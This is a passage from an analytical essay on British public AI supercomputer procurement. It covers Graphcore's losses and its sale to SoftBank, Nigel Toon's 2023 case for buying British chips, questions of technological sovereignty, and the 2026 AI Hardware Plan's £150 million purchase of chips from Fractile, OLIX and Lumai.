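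The wider programme did not rely wholly on Nvidia either. Dawn, the Cambridge machine, has around 1,000 Intel GPUs, and UKRI has let applicants for large projects choose between it and Isambard-AI. Dawn also took time to reach users. A minister told the UK Parliament in April 2026 that in July 2024 it had offered only limited early access, on about 400 chips. The government's page *AI Research Resource* (2026) has listed AMD as a partner since August 2026. All three companies are American, so this variety does little to address Toon's industrial argument, but it answers part of his complaint about dependence on a single supplier.

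### Two other criticisms of the 2023 plans

Some critics thought that the government's main mistake was planning on too small a scale. In June 2023, Tony Blair, a former prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published a joint report. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) called for 30,000 accelerators in the AI Research Resource instead of 3,000. Macon-Cooney and colleagues believed that 3,000 was about a tenth of the number OpenAI had used to train one model. The report also called for exascale capacity within a year, with rented computers if necessary.

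Isambard-AI and Dawn together have about 6,450 accelerators, which is twice the original plan but only about a fifth of the 30,000 that the Blair–Hague report proposed. McIntosh-Smith values a GH200 at about £25,000, so 30,000 of them would cost about £750 million, excluding buildings and electricity. They would also need about 27 megawatts if each used as much power as an accelerator in Isambard-AI. Demand from researchers and start-ups suggests that the report was right that the UK needed more computing capacity, though the government could hardly have built so much in a year.

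A target of that size would have favoured Nvidia even more in the short run, because few companies could supply so many chips. But Macon-Cooney and colleagues shared some of Toon's worries. They doubted that Britain should rely solely on imported chips, and asked for an outside review of whether the state should subsidise domestic capacity, to be done within six months. They also proposed an agency that would buy promising technology early and accept frequent failures. It would have made more sense to try IPUs through such an agency than through the contract for a national supercomputer.

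Another group of critics cared less about who made the chips than about what people did with them. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, welcomed the AI Research Resource but called the review a missed opportunity, because it made no practical recommendations for governing risky uses of computing power. Large collections of chips are easy to count and hard to copy, they argued, so governments can oversee them more easily than data or algorithms. Their argument covers GPUs and IPUs alike. They made four proposals:

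- Researchers who want more computing time from the public resource should meet stricter requirements, such as outside review of their systems.
- Companies should report very large training runs to the government, and might later need a licence for them.
- Firms that sell very large amounts of computing should check who their customers are, as banks do.
- Academics should get access to the leading companies' finished models, so that they can study them without training their own.

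The public resource now has different access routes. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes one for first-time users and another that gives small firms up to 20,000 GPU hours. The routes differ by users' experience, type of organisation and the amount of computing time they need, whereas Whittlestone and colleagues wanted closer safety checks for larger allocations.

Even strict rules for Isambard-AI would have covered only a small part of the risk that concerned them. The largest allocation in UKRI's call for big projects was a million GPU hours over six months, equivalent to running about 230 GPUs continuously. Companies training the most powerful models use many thousands, in their own or rented data centres. Using British chips in Isambard-AI would not affect those companies, but the proposals on reporting and customer checks would apply to them.

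## What happened after 2023 and which arguments it supports

### Would a public order have saved Graphcore?

In October 2023, the month of Bristol's contract with HPE, Graphcore warned in its annual accounts that it might run out of money. Data Center Dynamics' *Graphcore's losses grow, AI chip company seeks new funding to survive* reports that the company lost $205 million in 2022 and needed new funds by May 2024. It had already cut its workforce by a fifth, to 494, and closed operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea. Revenue had dropped sharply after Microsoft, Graphcore's first customer, decided not to use its chips, according to Sumability's *British AI Chipmaker Graphcore Faces Uncertain Future After Revenue Plunge*.

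The AI Research Resource's original £100 million was worth about $122 million at the time. Graphcore lost about $17 million a month in 2022, so even if it had won the whole sum and spent nothing on making the computers, the money would have covered only about seven months of losses. The 3,000 IPUs that Toon offered would have brought in about $44 million, or eleven weeks of losses, at the price per chip that Graphcore planned for its Good computer.

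That calculation is a little pessimistic, because Graphcore was cutting its costs. Bloomberg Law's *UK's Nvidia Rival, Graphcore, Needs Funds After Loss Widens* (2023) reports that Graphcore had $157 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2022. If that was all it had to last until May 2024, it must have planned to spend roughly $9 million a month. At that rate, £100 million of pure profit would have lasted about 13 months. But a hardware order would not have been pure profit, because Graphcore had to pay TSMC for the chips and other suppliers for the rest of each system. A public order could have delayed the crisis but probably couldn't have ended it.

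A better argument for an order is that it would have brought in other customers. Companies and investors wary of an unfamiliar chip may feel safer once a national research centre relies on thousands of them. But Graphcore's revenue fell from $5 million in 2021 to $2.7 million in 2022, according to UKTN's *Bristol chip firm Graphcore seeks new investment as losses widen* (2023), even though Microsoft had taken its first chip and American national laboratories were testing its systems. A national supercomputer would have been a bigger and more public test than any of these. It might have persuaded investors to offer better terms, but it could also have shown thousands of researchers how much work it took to use IPUs.

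Graphcore had raised more than $700 million from investors, and SoftBank bought it in July 2024 for less than that, according to Sifted's *Graphcore cofounder exits company one year on from SoftBank acquisition* (2025).

Toon's own explanation at the time was about capital rather than orders. Outlook Business' *SoftBank Acquires AI ChipMaker Graphcore for Undisclosed Amount* reports that he partly blamed British pension funds' lack of interest in growing start-ups. He called the sums rivals were investing "utterly massive" and said Graphcore had still competed with them on technology.

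Pension funds could suit a chip designer, because a new chip takes years to develop and much of a pension fund's money can stay invested for decades. But the funds that stayed out of Graphcore were right to do so, because one that bought shares at the 2020 valuation of $2.8 billion would have lost at least three quarters of its money in the sale, unless its shares carried special protection. Graphcore had also raised hundreds of millions of dollars without the pension funds, and its difficulty in 2023 was that it had sold very little.

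Graphcore's funding and growth under SoftBank still give Toon's explanation some support. Particle News' *SoftBank Puts $457 Million Into Graphcore to Bolster AI Chip Ambitions* reports that SoftBank paid that sum for a single new share, and that Graphcore expected more money the same year. The payment was almost four times the £100 million tender. Toon wrote in July 2026 that the company was approaching 1,000 employees, about twice as many as at the end of 2022, and would move into a new headquarters in Bristol that September. Some of the growth is outside Britain. Graphcore has opened development centres in Texas and in Bengaluru, India, where it plans a £1 billion campus. But SoftBank was willing to pay for years of losses, and that did far more for the company than the 2023 tender could have done.

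### What does sovereignty require?

Toon had warned about a loss of "tech sovereignty", and ministers now use similar language. The term covers at least five things, and a country can have some of them without the others.

| Part of the system | What control of it helps to prevent | Isambard-AI | A machine with Graphcore's IPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Foreign authorities seizing the machine or its data | Bristol | Britain |
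| Operator | Outsiders deciding who can use it | University of Bristol | Probably a British research body |
| Chip design | A foreign government or supplier withholding the next chips | United States | Mostly Britain |
| Manufacture | A war or blockade cutting off supplies | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Owner of the chip designer | Decisions abroad to move staff or drop the product | American company | Japanese company since July 2024 |

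The sovereignty case for an earmark therefore depends on design and ownership, and Graphcore came under foreign ownership 16 months after Toon's letter.

If the government had bought IPUs in 2023, they would have kept working after SoftBank bought Graphcore. But the chips depend on Poplar, Graphcore's software, which needs updates as new kinds of AI model appear. SoftBank would have decided how long to provide those updates and whether to sell Britain the next generation of chips. The government could have protected itself in the contract, for example by requiring a long period of support and a right to the source code if Graphcore abandoned the product. Toon's three requests did not include any such protections.

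A supercomputer contract is also an indirect way to keep a company British-owned. Since January 2022 ministers have had the power to block takeovers that threaten national security, including in AI and computing hardware. They could have used it if Graphcore's ownership mattered enough. But blocking the sale would not have provided the money the company needed, so ministers would have had to find a British buyer or cover the losses themselves.

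The strongest industrial reason for an earmark was to keep a team of chip designers in Britain. The team is still in Bristol, and no earmark was necessary to keep it there. It is less clear whether the team makes Britain more secure, since its Japanese owner now sets its priorities.

The UK government took a fairly modest view of sovereignty in its AI Hardware Plan of June 2026. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that Britain would seek "strategic leverage" in a few areas, above all chip design, rather than try to "replicate every part of global supply chains". The idea is that a country whose designs others need has something to bargain with if they restrict supplies. The plan also presents Arm as a British success because of its Cambridge headquarters and its engineering, although SoftBank owns most of its shares, and Graphcore would also count as British by that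 standard.

According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the science department, the host institution will run the government's next AI supercomputer, but the department will keep control over who may use it. BTW Media's *UK opens host site EOI £750m sovereign AI supercomputer* describes this as sovereignty through a division of authority among the department, the host and the suppliers. This sensible description shows why a British chip is neither necessary nor sufficient for sovereignty. A minister would depend on the access rules for computing time in an emergency and on the suppliers for replacement chips in three years.

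### Can a government buy well from domestic chip firms?

The 2023 spending plans turned out to be unreliable for any supplier. In August 2024 the new Labour government cancelled the exascale machine at Edinburgh, saying that the Conservatives had promised the money without budgeting for it. It also withdrew £500 million from the AI Research Resource. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. Most of the £900 million that Toon wanted a share of was for the exascale machine, so a British supplier could have hired engineers because a share was reserved for British companies, then lost the work less than a year and a half after the Budget. The reserved share would not have given it even the partial protection of a signed contract.

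In November 2025 the government offered to spend up to £100 million on AI chips for public supercomputers, subject to due diligence, once the companies' hardware reached a performance benchmark. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a House of Lords committee that the aim was to see British chips "deployed alongside established vendors" (Narayan 2025, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*). *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* (Smyth and Heikkilä 2025) reports that the government modelled the scheme on its purchases of Covid vaccines, and that Kendall conceded that £100 million "sounds small".

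This is an advance purchase commitment, which the government calls an advance market commitment. The buyer sets a technical standard and promises to buy products that meet it. The company and its investors pay to develop the chip and lose their money if it doesn't meet the standard, while the government takes the risk that nobody else will want it. The arrangement is a more demanding version of the 2023 review's "buyer of first resort". Unlike an earmark, which guarantees that some British firm gets paid even if its chips are mediocre, it pays only for chips that meet the standard.

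The Hardware Plan raised the commitment to £150 million and set it within a larger purchase, a £750 million AI supercomputer that will combine several kinds of chip. The budget has three parts:

- £150 million for new chips under the advance purchase commitment, for a first phase due in early 2028.
- £250 million for other specialised chips, for a second phase due in the financial year 2029–30.
- £350 million for hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and related infrastructure.

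The mixed-chip machine is separate from Edinburgh's. Some press reports put it there, an understandable mistake because both have budgets of £750 million. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes the Edinburgh computer as an addition to the Hardware Plan, for high-precision modelling of things like the climate and new materials. That summer, DSIT was still looking for a host for the mixed-chip machine, and possible hosts had until 10 August 2026 to come forward.

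The new chips are for inference, which means running a trained model. Inference suits newcomers better than training does. To produce each token of text, a chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, which a GH200 in Isambard-AI needs about 3.5 milliseconds to read. It would take at least 16 Bow IPUs to hold the model, but together they could read it in about 0.2 milliseconds, plus some time to pass results to one another. The gap matters less when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once for all of them. Lock-in is also weaker for inference. A researcher who sends questions to a finished model doesn't need to know which chip is running it, so the supplier can adapt the model once for everyone.

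Graphcore had therefore bet on fast on-chip memory, which has become more valuable since 2023. That strengthens Toon's argument for a variety of chips, but not the case for making IPUs the main processors of a machine that researchers wanted for training.

#### How the plan compares with Toon's requests

The plan comes closest to meeting Toon's request that British accelerators work alongside conventional processors and GPUs, because a mixed-chip machine can include all three. The plan also includes software to coordinate the different chips, and DSIT asked possible hosts how they would help install and test unfamiliar hardware. Toon's letter had left out this practical work.

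The government only partly met the request for "a large percentage". More than half of the £750 million is for specialised chips, but the plan reserves none of it for British firms. Ministers wrote that British companies were "well placed to compete", which Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* notes is not a guarantee. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) could not tell whether the official phrase "innovative startups and British firms" meant one group or two, and concluded that Britain had favoured its own firms without adopting full protectionism.

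The performance condition is strict as written. The UK government says suppliers must offer hardware that "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". That standard keeps rising because Nvidia regularly releases new chips, while a start-up's design may take years to reach production. A chip that beats the best GPU of 2026 could be ordinary by the time the machine's first phase opens in 2028.

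The government accepted no part of the request to resist large foreign companies. It plans to keep working with "established global providers", which are likely to supply the machine's general-purpose core.

The UK government lists Fractile, OLIX, Lumai, Oriole Networks and Salience Labs as leading British AI hardware firms, but Graphcore does not appear in the plan. Foreign ownership is not necessarily the reason, since the plan welcomes "internationally headquartered firms" that do valuable work in Britain.

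#### The first purchases and investments

The government planned to award the £150 million in summer 2026 but announced the winners on 6 December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) names them as Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, whose contracts total £146.8 million. Lumai, which grew out of research at Oxford, computes with light instead of electrical signals. The department expects the purchases to create 450 jobs.

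A fifth of the new machine's budget has gone to British chip designers without a formal quota. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they won purely on merit. In June the science department told Parliament that it did not choose suppliers by nationality, but by December the government was listing these contracts under "Buying British" in the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026). All three companies may well have offered the best inference chips, but a government that wants a British winner has a reason to write the standard to fit one. Publishing the benchmark results would be the easiest way to show that it had not done so.

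The state also owns shares in two of the three winners. Its Sovereign AI fund invested in OLIX in a funding round announced in August 2026. In November the fund and the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, joined a round of more than £500 million for Fractile, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Fractile won its contract less than a month later. It makes sense to combine investment with contracts, since Graphcore's history suggests that an order without capital is not enough. But the government now profits if these companies do well, and it also has to decide whether their chips meet its standard, so a separate body should probably do the testing.

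The shares also don't determine who will own Fractile in ten years. The November round valued the company at more than £5 billion, and the other investors included CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company. Computer Weekly gives the Sovereign AI fund's typical investment as between £1 million and £10 million. Even £10 million would buy only about 0.2% of Fractile at that valuation, far too little to stop a sale. Stan (2026), in *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*, described the chip purchases as a way to stop such companies leaving for the United States. The purchases may encourage a firm to stay, but Graphcore's owners sold it because they needed money, and a future offer for Fractile could be very hard to refuse.

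The size of the contracts also fits what happened to Graphcore. The three companies will receive an average of about £49 million each, roughly a tenth of what Fractile raised in a single round. Fractile had raised another £165 million in May, so investors were already funding it before the government named it as a supplier. They may have expected a public order, but the order can't be the company's main source of money.

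The government is spending £9.8 million on a specialist supercomputer at Durham University, where British firms can show possible customers how their hardware handles real AI work. This may be the most useful part of the new policy for a company in Graphcore's old position, and it is one of the cheapest. It lets a start-up and the government find out whether researchers can use the start-up's chips before the government buys thousands of them. If such a machine had existed in 2023, Toon and the officials who specified GPUs could have argued over test results.

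The government has designed a better purchase than either the GPU-only tender or an earmark, but it is too early to say that it has bought well, because the chips still have to arrive, meet the standard and attract users.

### Toon's move to venture capital

Toon stepped down as Graphcore's executive chair on 31 July 2026, seven weeks after the Hardware Plan came out. Simon Knowles, his co-founder, had left the previous summer. Toon has since co-founded BlankPage Capital, a venture capital firm that will invest in semiconductor and AI companies. This fits his explanation of Graphcore's sale. The Hardware Plan is also meant to increase the supply of capital. It proposes bringing in pension funds and up to £150 million of public money for a hardware fund run by the American investors Playground Global.

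Toon's farewell post does not mention the plan. He wrote that Britain and Europe need "many more companies like Graphcore" and that he would work to increase UK economic growth. If BlankPage invests in British chip designers, he will again have a commercial interest in whether the government buys from them.
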